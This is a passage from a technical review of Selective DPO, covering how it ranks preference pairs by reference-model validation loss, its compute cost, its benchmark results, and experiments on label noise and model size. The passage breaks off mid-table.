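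In a summary for general readers, Gao and colleagues describe the order as "reflecting an intrinsic difficulty tied to model capacity", but intrinsic difficulty and difficulty that depends on capacity are different properties. If difficulty is intrinsic to a pair, the same pairs should be hard for all models. If it depends on capacity, a model with 9 billion parameters should have some skills that a model with 2 billion lacks, and should learn the pairs that need those skills relatively earlier. The more closely the two models' rankings agree, the fewer such shifts there can be. The capacity claim can still hold if all models share one ranking and larger models can use more of the ranked pairs, but testing that requires experiments that vary model size.

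A pair can also have a high validation loss even if the model is able to learn it. Because the reference models that score a pair never train on it, its loss depends on how well the other pairs predict its label. If a simple distinction appears in only ten pairs, each reference model has about five of them to learn from, and all ten may rank as hard. The model might learn the distinction easily from more examples, but a filter that discards these ten pairs leaves it with none. A correctly labeled pair can also rank as hard and be discarded if its label goes against a common bias in the data, such as a preference for longer answers.

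An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish examples that are too difficult for a model from noise. They took a model partway through training on the synthetic task and trained it for 10,000 more steps. In one version, they replaced the answers to 5% of the training examples with random wrong ones, choosing examples that the model had not learned even by the end of a much longer run. The test loss followed almost the same path as with the correct answers. When they instead corrupted examples that the model had learned early, it forgot some of what it had learned.

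At that stage, correct answers to the unlearned examples helped training no more than wrong ones did, much as in the one-parameter model of the previous section. The experiment did not test whether training on these examples, with either correct or wrong answers, was worse than leaving them out. When Wang and colleagues later changed the training mixture, they kept these examples and reduced the share of the easiest ones instead. They reasoned that some of the unlearned examples might become learnable. Their models were learning a task from scratch by predicting answers, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

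### The Selective DPO procedure

Selective DPO turns validation loss into a filter as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a fresh copy of the SFT model on each half with ordinary DPO, in random order. This produces two reference models.
3. Score every pair with the reference model that trained on the other half.
4. Repeat the first three steps with two new random splits, for a total of six reference models and three scores per pair.
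5. Average the three scores and sort the pairs from the lowest mean to the highest.
6. Keep the easiest share of the pairs, for example the first 50%.
7. Train the SFT model on the retained pairs with DPO, from easy to difficult.

Here is an invented example with five pairs and a retained share of 60%:

| Pair | Score from split 1 | Score from split 2 | Score from split 3 | Validation loss (mean) | Result |
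|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Keep, train first |
| B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 | Keep, train second |
| C | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.63 | Keep, train third |
| D | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Discard |
| E | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Discard |

Suppose the first split puts A and C in one half and B, D and E in the other. The model trained on B, D and E then scores A and C, and the model trained on A and C scores B, D and E. The next two splits group the pairs differently, so each pair's three scores come from three different models.

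The two discarded pairs, D and E, are hard in different ways. All three models that scored E favoured the rejected response, with losses well above 0.69. D is close to chance, and two of its three models slightly favoured the chosen response. Its loss is also almost the same as that of C, which the filter keeps. A ranking based only on the first split would have kept D and discarded C.

Averaging losses instead of margins also makes unstable pairs seem more difficult. Margins of 0, 0 and 0 give a mean loss of 0.69, while margins of +1, 0 and −1 give 0.77, although both sets average zero.

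### The number of reference models

Gao and colleagues found that using more reference models raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They settled on six to balance performance against the computation required.

More models help because averaging removes some of the randomness of single runs. A standard formula from test theory gives a sense of the size of this effect. If single scores from two different splits have a correlation of r, then two separate averages of k such scores have an expected correlation of

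k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With an assumed r of 0.7, this gives 0.88 for the three scores per pair that six reference models provide. Using twelve models would raise it only to 0.93.

Averaging cannot remove errors that all the reference models share. These models start from the same SFT model and train on overlapping parts of the same dataset, so they are likely to make similar mistakes on unfamiliar topics or pick up the same bias towards long answers. Adding more reference models would make the ranking more repeatable but not a better measure of capacity. Scoring the pairs with a smaller model takes less compute, but it worked somewhat less well when Gao and colleagues tried it.

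### The retained share

The filter keeps a set percentage of the ranked pairs rather than every pair below a fixed loss. Gao and colleagues give two reasons: there is no agreed boundary between easy and difficult pairs, and the losses of different models have different scales. The drawback is that keeping 50% discards half of any dataset, even one in which every pair is correct and useful.

A cut at 50% can also remove many pairs that the reference models rank correctly. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters ranked 64.3% of test pairs correctly after DPO on another preference dataset, Anthropic-HH. If a reference model had that accuracy on held-out pairs, it would correctly rank the entire easiest half and another 14.3% of the dataset, which is more than a quarter of the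 discarded pairs.

No formula predicts the best share from the size of the model or the quality of the data, so it has to be found by trial and error. Gao and colleagues chose 50% for UltraFeedback based on their experiments on removing difficult pairs, and suggest tuning the share with an outside evaluator such as AlpacaEval 2. Those experiments used the AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge, so the final AlpacaEval 2 scores are not a fully independent test of the chosen share. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have different prompts, so they avoid this problem.

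### Training from easy to difficult

The last step of the procedure needs very little new code. According to glorgao's *SelectiveDPO*, the public repository for the paper, the only meaningful change to the standard DPO trainer is replacing random sampling with sequential sampling. The removal experiments show that most of the benefit comes from leaving out the difficult pairs, and that the order of the remaining pairs matters little.

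Some evidence supports matching examples to the stage of training. In the synthetic task, Wang and colleagues moved ten percentage points of the sampling probability from the easiest examples to those that the model would normally learn next. The model reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast when they made this change a quarter of the way through training, and 5.6 times as fast when they made it at three quarters. Increasing the share of examples that were far too easy or far too hard for that stage made little difference, and sometimes slowed learning.

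Selective DPO partly does this by moving through the ranking from easy to difficult, but it fixes the ranking and the cut before the final run starts. Huang, Ban and colleagues object to selecting pairs before training. They tracked the DPO losses of 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that the pairs' relative difficulty changed. Their own method chooses pairs from each batch during training. The order could still be stable across runs, since pairs could change places in the same way each time. But the finding means that a ranking from reference models that have finished training may not describe what is difficult for a model that has just begun.

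### Computing cost

Gao and colleagues state that reproducing Selective DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 GPU hours on H100s, or one hour on their eight-GPU machine. They do not say whether this includes the six reference models, which account for most of the training. Each reference model trains on half of the data, so together they equal three full passes. The final run, on the retained 50% of pairs, adds half a pass. The total is 3.5 passes, compared with one for ordinary DPO, plus scoring every pair three times.

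Huang, Ban and colleagues timed the procedure on eight A100 GPUs, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 58,000 pairs of the model's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

| Stage | Passes through the data | Hours on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 3 | 6.0 |
| Final run on the easiest half | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Selective DPO in total | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Ordinary DPO on all pairs | 1 | 2.3 |

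The paper's text gives slightly different figures: 5.1 hours for training the reference models and 6.0 hours in total. The 0.9 hours missing from the first figure may be the time spent on scoring. By either set of figures, Selective DPO took between 2.5 and just over 3 times as long as ordinary DPO.

The figure of 8 GPU hours almost certainly covers only the final run. In the A100 test, the final run took 9.6 GPU hours and the whole procedure took 57.6. The whole procedure would take 8 GPU hours only if an H100 were about seven times as fast as an A100, which is far more than the real difference. The public code also suggests this. glorgao marks the scoring step as optional and supplies validation losses for four models, so anyone repeating the paper's experiments can skip the reference models. Someone with a new model or dataset would need three more passes, which would add about 48 GPU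 hours if the final half-pass takes 8.

Developers need to compute the ranking only once for each model and dataset, and they can reuse it to try keeping different shares of the pairs. Each share still requires its own final training run and evaluation. Gao and colleagues also tested five learning rates for each of their two main models, which adds runs, although ordinary DPO needs similar tuning.

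The selection method of Qi and colleagues takes less compute at this stage because it scores each pair once and trains no new models. But it requires a model that has already gone through preference training, so it saves the most compute for developers who already have a suitable one.

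## Experiments that remove the difficult pairs

Most of the evidence that difficult pairs do harm comes from one set of experiments, in which Gao and colleagues trained the same models with and without the pairs that had the highest validation loss. They then compared Selective DPO with other training methods on the standard benchmarks and tested three other explanations for the harm.

### Training with and without the difficult pairs

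The experiment used Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All four had gone through SFT on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k, but not through preference training. Each model then made a single pass of DPO over either binarized UltraFeedback or the smaller Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, under one of three conditions:

1. All the pairs, in random order. This is ordinary DPO.
2. All the pairs, from easy to difficult.
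3. Only the easiest pairs, in random order. Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k.

They ran each condition with three random seeds and scored checkpoints during training. Each score was the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by the reward model ArmoRM.

All four models scored higher when trained on only the easier pairs, with both datasets. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. Models that saw the easier pairs in order of increasing difficulty scored about the same as models that saw them shuffled, so the gain came mainly from leaving the difficult pairs out.

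The decline at the end of the easy-to-difficult runs would be weak evidence by itself, because the last pairs in a run can affect the finished model disproportionately. Comparing the first and third conditions avoids this problem because both use random order, but those runs also differ in length. With batches of 64 pairs, a full pass over UltraFeedback takes about 950 updates, and a pass over the easiest half takes about 480. A run on a random half of the data would separate the effect of difficulty from that of shorter training. The midpoint of the random-order run is a rough substitute because the model has seen a random half by then, although its learning rate may still be higher than at the end of a shorter run.

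Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for ordinary DPO, which favoured it over the other two conditions. They tried five rates on the random-order runs and used the best one for all three conditions. Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback may be an exception, because the best rate there was the highest they tried, and ordinary DPO might have done better with a higher one.

All these runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. With the paper's settings, LoRA trains about 42 million parameters in Mistral-7B, or 0.6% of the total. If capacity means what a model can learn under a given training method, LoRA may reduce it. The same model should then tolerate fewer difficult pairs with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Repeating the three conditions with full fine-tuning would test this without changing the model.

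The difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback than on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Gao and colleagues connect this to the mislabelled pairs in UltraFeedback and the higher quality of the Argilla data. This difference is expected if wrong labels cause part of the harm. Limited capacity would explain it only if UltraFeedback also contains more pairs that are correctly labelled but too hard for the model. The harm on Argilla is better evidence for the capacity explanation, although some of the highest-loss pairs there are also mislabelled.

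### Benchmark scores after full training

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, in order of increasing difficulty. They compared the results with those of ordinary DPO and of methods that keep every pair but change the labels or the loss.

Two of the methods compared are meant for noisy labels. Label flipping reverses the labels that are wrong according to ArmoRM, and label smoothing treats every label as having a 60% chance of being right. Two others, SimPO and WPO, were the strongest competitors. SimPO (Meng and colleagues) scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives less weight to pairs whose responses the model being trained would be unlikely to generate.

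Scores for Mistral-7B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| DPO with label flipping | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 7.3 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
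| Selective DPO, LoRA | 25.4 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

Scores for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| DPO with label flipping | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 7.7 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 17.7 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
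| SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 | 7.7 |
| WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| Selective DPO, LoRA | 21.1 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 7.8 |
| Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 8.0 |

The comparison also included seven older alternatives to DPO, all of which scored below SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

With full training, Selective DPO had or tied for the highest score on every benchmark. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.4 points higher than ordinary DPO's for Mistral-7B and 9.8 points higher for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues report these gains as "9–16%" in the paper's abstract and as 9–16 points in their summary for general readers. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points.

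The lead over WPO was much narrower, at 2.7 points in length-controlled win rate and 0.3 points on Arena-Hard for Mistral-7B, and 1.8 and 1.0 points for Llama-3-8B. WPO therefore achieved most of the improvement over ordinary DPO without discarding any pairs. Some of the 2.7-point lead could be luck, because when Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with WPO using five random seeds, the length-controlled win rate had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

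Gao and colleagues also compared Selective DPO with SimPO and WPO on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and tuned the learning rate for all three methods. Selective DPO had higher raw win rates, but its length-controlled win rates were similar to those of the other two.

### The DPO baseline

Gao and colleagues took most of the scores for other methods, including ordinary DPO, from the paper by Meng and colleagues. Meng and colleagues tuned DPO with some care, searching over four learning rates and three values of β, and warned that earlier papers may have reported weak baselines because of poor tuning.

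Even so, Zhou and colleagues got a better result from ordinary DPO. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with five random seeds and reached an average length-controlled win rate of 20.6% and a raw win rate of 18.6%, compared with 15.1% and 12.5% in the borrowed scores. Their runs may also be a closer match for Selective DPO, because they started from the same public SFT checkpoint that Gao and colleagues list for Mistral-7B, while Meng and colleagues describe training their own SFT models.

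| Gain of Selective DPO on Mistral-7B | Over the borrowed DPO scores | Over the DPO scores of Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 12.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Raw win rate | 16.4 points | 10.3 points |

With the second baseline, the length-controlled gain shrinks by nearly half but is still several times the standard deviation of 0.7 points between the DPO runs. Gao and colleagues report the same WPO scores for Mistral-7B as Zhou and colleagues, so the comparison by Gao and colleagues is between WPO and DPO results from different teams.

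There is also some evidence that the borrowed baseline is fair. Meng and colleagues did not test label flipping or label smoothing, so the scores for those methods presumably come from runs by Gao and colleagues. These scores are within a point of the borrowed DPO scores for both models. If flipping and smoothing have little effect, ordinary DPO would have scored about as low in the same set-up. Zhou and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, so their results can't serve as a second baseline for the other model.

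Gao and colleagues ran ordinary DPO themselves in the three-condition experiment, so its results do not depend on scores taken from other work. This makes it the better evidence that removing the difficult pairs helps. The size of the benefit on the standard benchmarks is less certain.

### Longer answers

The raw and length-controlled win rates suggest that the filter made answers longer. For both models trained with ordinary DPO, the raw win rate is lower than the length-controlled one, which usually means that the answers were shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. For both fully trained Selective DPO models, the raw win rate is higher. Correcting for length reduces the gain over DPO by 4.4 points for Mistral-7B and 3.1 points for Llama-3-8B, about 30% of the gain in each case.

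The LoRA version of Llama-3-8B does not show this reversal. Its raw win rate is still lower than its length-controlled one, and it gains only 2.8 and 2.9 points over ordinary DPO. This suggests that the filter helps less when answers do not get longer, although the comparison is uneven because the DPO model was fully trained rather than trained with LoRA.

On Arena-Hard, Selective DPO gained 6.6 points for Mistral-7B and 8.2 for Llama-3-8B. However, this benchmark does not correct for length. Meng and colleagues suspected that it favors long answers, because another method that sometimes beat SimPO on it wrote answers about 50% longer.

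The methods score almost the same on MT-Bench here too. The GPT-4 rating rose from 7.3 to 7.4 for Mistral-7B and from 7.7 to 8.0 for Llama-3-8B. Meng and colleagues attribute small differences on this benchmark to chance, since it has only 80 prompts and rates each answer separately.

### Keeping more or less than half

Gao and colleagues also varied the share of pairs they kept, and performance was best at an intermediate share. Performance fell when they kept more pairs, which they attribute to the model's limited capacity. It also fell when they kept very few, because the model then saw only the simplest pairs. The best share depended on the dataset and the model, and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k it rose with model size.

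A peak in the middle of the curve does not show why adding the remaining, more difficult pairs is harmful. Wrong labels could produce the same curve even in a model with enough capacity. If they are concentrated among the most difficult pairs, each added block of pairs improves the model until the errors outweigh the useful examples.

Retaining a larger share of the pairs also increases the number of updates and, because Selective DPO trains from easy to difficult, makes the final updates come from harder pairs. Comparing each share with a random subset of the same size would control for the number of updates, and shuffling the pairs at each share would remove the difference in the final updates.

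The choice of 50% also relied on the AlpacaEval prompts, but this probably did little to inflate the AlpacaEval 2 scores. With 805 prompts and a true win rate of 25%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so picking the best of a few shares on the same prompts could add a point or two by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a length-controlled gain of 6.7 or 12.0 points, especially since the earlier experiments used a different judge. A more serious limitation is that 50% was chosen for chat benchmarks. At that share, Mistral-7B did much worse on a mathematics test, as a later section discusses.

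### Flipping the hardest labels

Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult pairs did harm because their labels were wrong, using Mistral-7B and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They sorted the pairs by validation loss, reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained on all the pairs in that order. If wrong labels were the cause, reversing them should have removed the harm. The win rate still dropped, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

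The conclusion is too strong, because reversing every label also makes the correct ones wrong. The hardest 40% of this dataset is about 2,800 pairs. If 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would correct 840 and make the other 1,960 wrong.

| Share of the 2,800 labels that are wrong | Wrong labels before flipping | Wrong labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280 | 2,520 |
| 30% | 840 | 1,960 |
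| 50% | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 70% | 1,960 | 840 |

Flipping the labels reduces errors only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 30% are wrong, flipping makes the model train on more than twice as many wrong labels, so its win rate should drop whether or not the original 840 errors did harm. The test is evidence against the idea that most of the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but it cannot rule out that a smaller number of wrong labels does serious harm.

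The result also counts against the simplest version of the capacity explanation, because in the one-parameter model described earlier, flipping unlearnable pairs helps as much as flipping mislabelled ones. How strongly it counts depends on how many of the 2,800 pairs looked reversed, meaning that their validation loss was above 0.69. If the scoring models ranked 65% of all pairs correctly, the other 35% would make up seven-eighths of the hardest 40%, and flipping would make nearly all of that group look easy. If the scoring models ranked 80% correctly, only half of the group would look reversed, and flipping would create as many conflicts as it removed.

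The choice of dataset also makes the test less informative. Label noise is a more plausible cause of harm on UltraFeedback, but Gao and colleagues did not report flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in that dataset.

The benchmark comparison on UltraFeedback included a more selective kind of flipping, which reversed only the labels that ArmoRM judged to be wrong. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Llama-3-8B. It is better evidence than the blanket flip because it leaves most correct labels alone. These gains are small compared with those from removing the difficult pairs, which suggests that the label errors ArmoRM can detect explain little of the harm.

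The small gain from the selective flip is a net result, because ArmoRM makes mistakes and some of its changes will have replaced correct labels with wrong ones. AlpacaEval 2 may also have undervalued the corrections. Its judge is GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses. If the two models have the same preferences, moving the labels towards ArmoRM's preferences could lower a model's score even when the new labels are better.

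Label smoothing is a weaker test. When each label has a 60% chance of being right, the usual form of the smoothed loss is

loss = −0.6 · log σ(m) − 0.4 · log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest at a scaled margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, for every pair in the dataset. Beyond that margin, it penalises the model for becoming more confident, even on pairs with obviously correct labels. The method suits labels that are wrong at random. If the wrong labels are mostly among the difficult pairs, smoothing weakens training on the easy pairs for no benefit. Its failure to improve on ordinary DPO is therefore weak evidence about label errors among the difficult pairs.

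### Mixing in random pairs

Another possible explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained from easy to difficult pairs loses what it learned from the easy ones once it stops seeing them. To test this, Gao and colleagues filled part of every batch with pairs chosen at random from the whole range of difficulty and took the rest in order of difficulty. Models trained on these mixed batches did no better than those trained on fully sorted ones.

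Forgetting was already an unlikely explanation for the main result, because ordinary DPO mixes easy and difficult pairs throughout training, and the model still does worse than one trained only on the easy pairs. The test with mixed batches also shows that the decline in the sorted runs is not simply due to the model no longer training on easy pairs.

Neither result rules out a conflict between the two groups. In the Argilla pairs that Gao and colleagues reproduce, the chosen response is the concise one among those ranked easiest, but often the verbose one among those ranked most difficult. Mixing both kinds in every batch still gives the model contradictory examples of style.

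### Changing the learning rate

Finally, Gao and colleagues tested whether a poorly chosen learning rate caused the harm. The win rate still declined when they raised or lowered the learning rate for the sorted runs, and a lower learning rate did not delay the decline.

This result helps address the difference in training length noted above. If the models got worse because they had trained for too long and drifted too far from their starting point, smaller steps should have delayed the decline. The decline still began at the same point in the ranking, so the pairs at that point are a more likely cause than the total amount of training. Gao and colleagues report that the decline begins near the 60% mark on this dataset, which is also where they made the cut for the third condition.

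The experiments did not vary β, which also affects how much the difficult pairs dominate the later updates. Varying β would show whether the harm depends on this feature of the DPO loss.

The tests of the blanket flip, the mixed batches and the learning rate used only Mistral-7B and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. With batches of 64, one pass over that dataset takes about 110 updates, and the last 44 use the hardest 40% of the pairs. A longer run on UltraFeedback, which has a larger share of wrong labels, might have given different results.

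### Confidence and likelihood displacement

None of the three tests addresses likelihood displacement. Gao and colleagues measured the probabilities that trained models assigned to their own answers to test prompts, but not to the chosen responses. Selective DPO models assigned higher probabilities to their own answers than ordinary DPO models assigned to theirs. This does not rule out displacement, because a model can assign high probabilities to its own answers even after the probability of the chosen responses has collapsed.

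Gao and colleagues take the higher confidence as a sign of fewer hallucinations (fluent but false statements). Confidence alone does not support this, because a model can be confident and wrong. The one-parameter model predicts the same rise in confidence when reversed-looking pairs are removed, but no improvement in ranking responses. Selective DPO, however, ranked the responses in test pairs more accurately than ordinary DPO, and with larger margins. The simple model does not predict this better ranking, which suggests that the difficult pairs had distorted the trained model's preferences as well as weakened them.

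## Experiments that vary the size of the model

If difficult pairs do harm because they exceed a model's capacity, a larger model should be able to use more of the same data. Gao and colleagues tested this with three sizes of one model family, and other researchers have varied model size or ability and measured difficulty in other ways. Most of the results fit this prediction, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in prior knowledge, resistance to noise and optimal learning rate.

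### Three sizes of Qwen-2.5

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, with ten runs per size. They sorted the pairs from easy to difficult by validation loss and measured how the win rate changed as the share of the data grew, again using ArmoRM as the judge. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the win rates and took the share at its peak as the best one to keep. The last two columns below give the approximate numbers of pairs and training updates for these shares, assuming batches of 64.

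| Parameters | Best retained share | Pairs, out of about 7,000 | Updates, out of about 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 63.7% | 4,500 | 70 |
| 7 billion | 71.2% | 5,000 | 78 |
| 14 billion | 81.3% | 5,700 | 89 |

The best share rises with model size, as the capacity claim predicts. Ten runs make each average more reliable, but there are only three models. If the best share were unrelated to size, three models would still fall in this order one time in six.

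The performance of Mistral-7B, which belongs to another model family, began to decline at about 60% of the same dataset, earlier than the peak of the Qwen model with less than half as many parameters. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one marks the start of a decline and the other the top of a fitted curve. Still, they suggest that parameter count is a poor predictor of the best share of the data to use across model families.

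Fitting a parabola can also create a trend of this kind. A parabola is symmetric, while a model usually improves quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose the win rate is proportional to 1 − e^(−kx), where x is the share of the data seen so far and k is the speed of learning. This curve never falls, but a parabola fitted to evenly spaced points along it peaks at 65% of the data if k is 10, 73% if k is 5 and 85% if k is 3. A model that learns more slowly therefore gets a later "best share", even if difficult pairs do it no harm. Win rates in the sorted runs of the removal experiments did fall towards the end, so the harm is not just a product of the fit, but the fit could account for part of the difference between sizes.

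The larger models may well have learned more slowly. In supervised fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model a quarter of the 3-billion model's learning rate. They list DPO learning rates for the 7-billion model but not for the 3- or 14-billion models. Changing the learning rate did not delay the decline in Mistral-7B, which counts against this explanation, but they did not repeat that test at other sizes.

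Small models can also deteriorate sooner under DPO on unsorted data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. With the same settings, the smallest model drifted much further from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to this. The smallest model's implicit reward also depended more on answer length. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features, much as the one-parameter model described earlier relies on the only feature available to it.

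This is another reason a 3-billion-parameter model might peak early in a sorted run, regardless of which pairs come last. Gao and colleagues could check for it by training models of each size on the same data in random order. If the peak still shifted as much with model size, the difficulty of the later pairs would not be the cause.

### Agreement between small and large models

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the same pairs were easy for all three model sizes, counting a pair as easy for a model if it fell within that model's best share. Pairs easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one, and pairs difficult for a large model were usually difficult for a smaller one.

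The cut-offs guarantee some of this agreement. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, has 81.3% of all pairs in its easy group, so if the two rankings were unrelated, 81.3% of the pairs that are easy for the smallest model would also be easy for the largest. Agreement on difficult pairs is more informative, because only 36.3% of the pairs that are difficult for the largest model would also be difficult for the smallest by chance.

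Even if all sizes ordered the pairs identically, that would not by itself support the capacity claim. About 1,200 pairs (17.6%) would still count as difficult for the smallest model and easy for the largest, because the two parabolas peak in different places. A better test would count how many of these pairs each model ranks correctly without having trained on them. If the larger model has skills that the smaller one lacks, it should rank clearly more of these pairs correctly.

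In a related trial, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that 3-billion-parameter reference models had ranked. This ranking helped, but slightly less than the 7-billion-parameter model's own. They concluded that selection works best when it fits the capacity of the model being trained. However, the smaller models may simply have been less accurate at identifying pairs that are mislabelled or poorly matched to the rest of the data. Testing a ranking by the 14-billion-parameter model would help to decide between these explanations. If the fit with capacity matters, that ranking should also do worse than the 7-billion-parameter model's own, but if accuracy matters, it should do at least as well.

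### Difficulty with reliable labels

None of these experiments separates difficulty from label noise, because some of the highest-loss pairs in the Argilla data are mislabelled. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to remove this problem by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores they treat as the true quality of each response. The smaller the gap between a pair's two scores, the harder they consider the pair.

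One study tested selecting training pairs by difficulty in reward modelling, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model samples several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. With all three methods, training on easier pairs worked better than training on harder ones, particularly for smaller base models. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often matched or outperformed training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

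This is strong evidence that more frequent label errors are not the only reason harder pairs are less useful. The greater advantage for smaller models also matches the capacity claim's prediction.

But the reward gap predicts validation loss poorly, as noted earlier, so filtering by one would discard largely different pairs than filtering by the other. Pairs with a small reward gap also have responses of nearly equal quality, so they may teach little to a model of any size. When training on the easiest fifth of pairs works only as well as training on the full dataset, the other pairs are redundant rather than harmful.

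Results for small reward models also conflict. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B as a reward model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins and found that these difficult pairs worked well. Their measure of difficulty again differs, so the conflict may be about which pairs are difficult rather than whether small models can learn from them.

### Mathematics problems with known answers

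Math problems can also have reliable labels, because their answers can be checked. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on problems from MATH, a benchmark with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They used GRPO with LoRA and compared training on levels 1–3 with training on all five.

Adding the harder problems lowered accuracy on the MATH test from 21.5% to 18.7% for the smallest model and from 38.4% to 36.6% for the middle one. The largest model's two results differed by 0.1 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model even did worse on level 5 problems after training on them, scoring 12.5% instead of 14.9%.

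Yadav and colleagues included two controls that Gao and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models lacks. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random subset the same size as levels 1–3, and it did worse than when trained on the full data, so shorter training does not explain the benefit. They also repeated the comparison at 0.5 billion parameters with full fine-tuning and saw a similar pattern, so the harm at that size does not depend on LoRA.

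They also tested the models on the MATH problems with numerical answers and added a third training set, GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems.

| Parameters | Trained on MATH levels 1–3 | Trained on MATH levels 1–5 | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.1% | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| 3 billion | 50.4% | 51.2% | 54.1% |

In the first two columns, adding the hard problems changes accuracy by −1.9, −0.4 and +0.8 points as the model grows, which fits the capacity claim. The last column does not fit it, because the easier dataset was the best choice for the two larger models and the worst for the smallest.

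Yadav and colleagues attribute the harm to erratic updates, which occur because a small model rarely solves hard problems and so gets very few rewards for correct answers. Their reward also gave extra weight to harder problems, which may have made this worse. DPO does not share this mechanism, because the dataset supplies a better response whether or not the model could have produced it. The two larger models also often reached the length limit before finishing an answer, which a higher limit might have fixed.

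*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), another GRPO study, reached the opposite conclusion about difficult data. The study estimated each problem's difficulty from how often the model failed it, then trained on only a tenth of the problems. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 34.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the easiest tenth. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 39.4 and 8.3 points. The hardest tenth also worked best for both sizes on a second task, tracking objects as they are swapped. These results give no sign that the smaller model needed easier data.

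The two studies may be compatible, because "hard" means something different in each. With GRPO, a model learns from a problem only when some of its sampled answers are right and others wrong. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34.1% of training steps with the hardest tenth of problems and in 3.7% with the easiest tenth. The model could therefore sometimes solve even the hardest grade-school problems, whereas a model with half a billion parameters often cannot solve a level 5 problem. Both results fit a rule that a model learns most from problems it can sometimes solve. But that rule concerns a model's current success rate, which depends on its training as well as its size.

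### Different abilities at the same size

Xiao and colleagues directly compared models with the same number of parameters. They measured the difficulty of UltraFeedback prompts by the average reward of a model's own answers, and trained each model with DPO on pairs built from those answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the hardest quarter of the prompts or on an equal number of easier ones.

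| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
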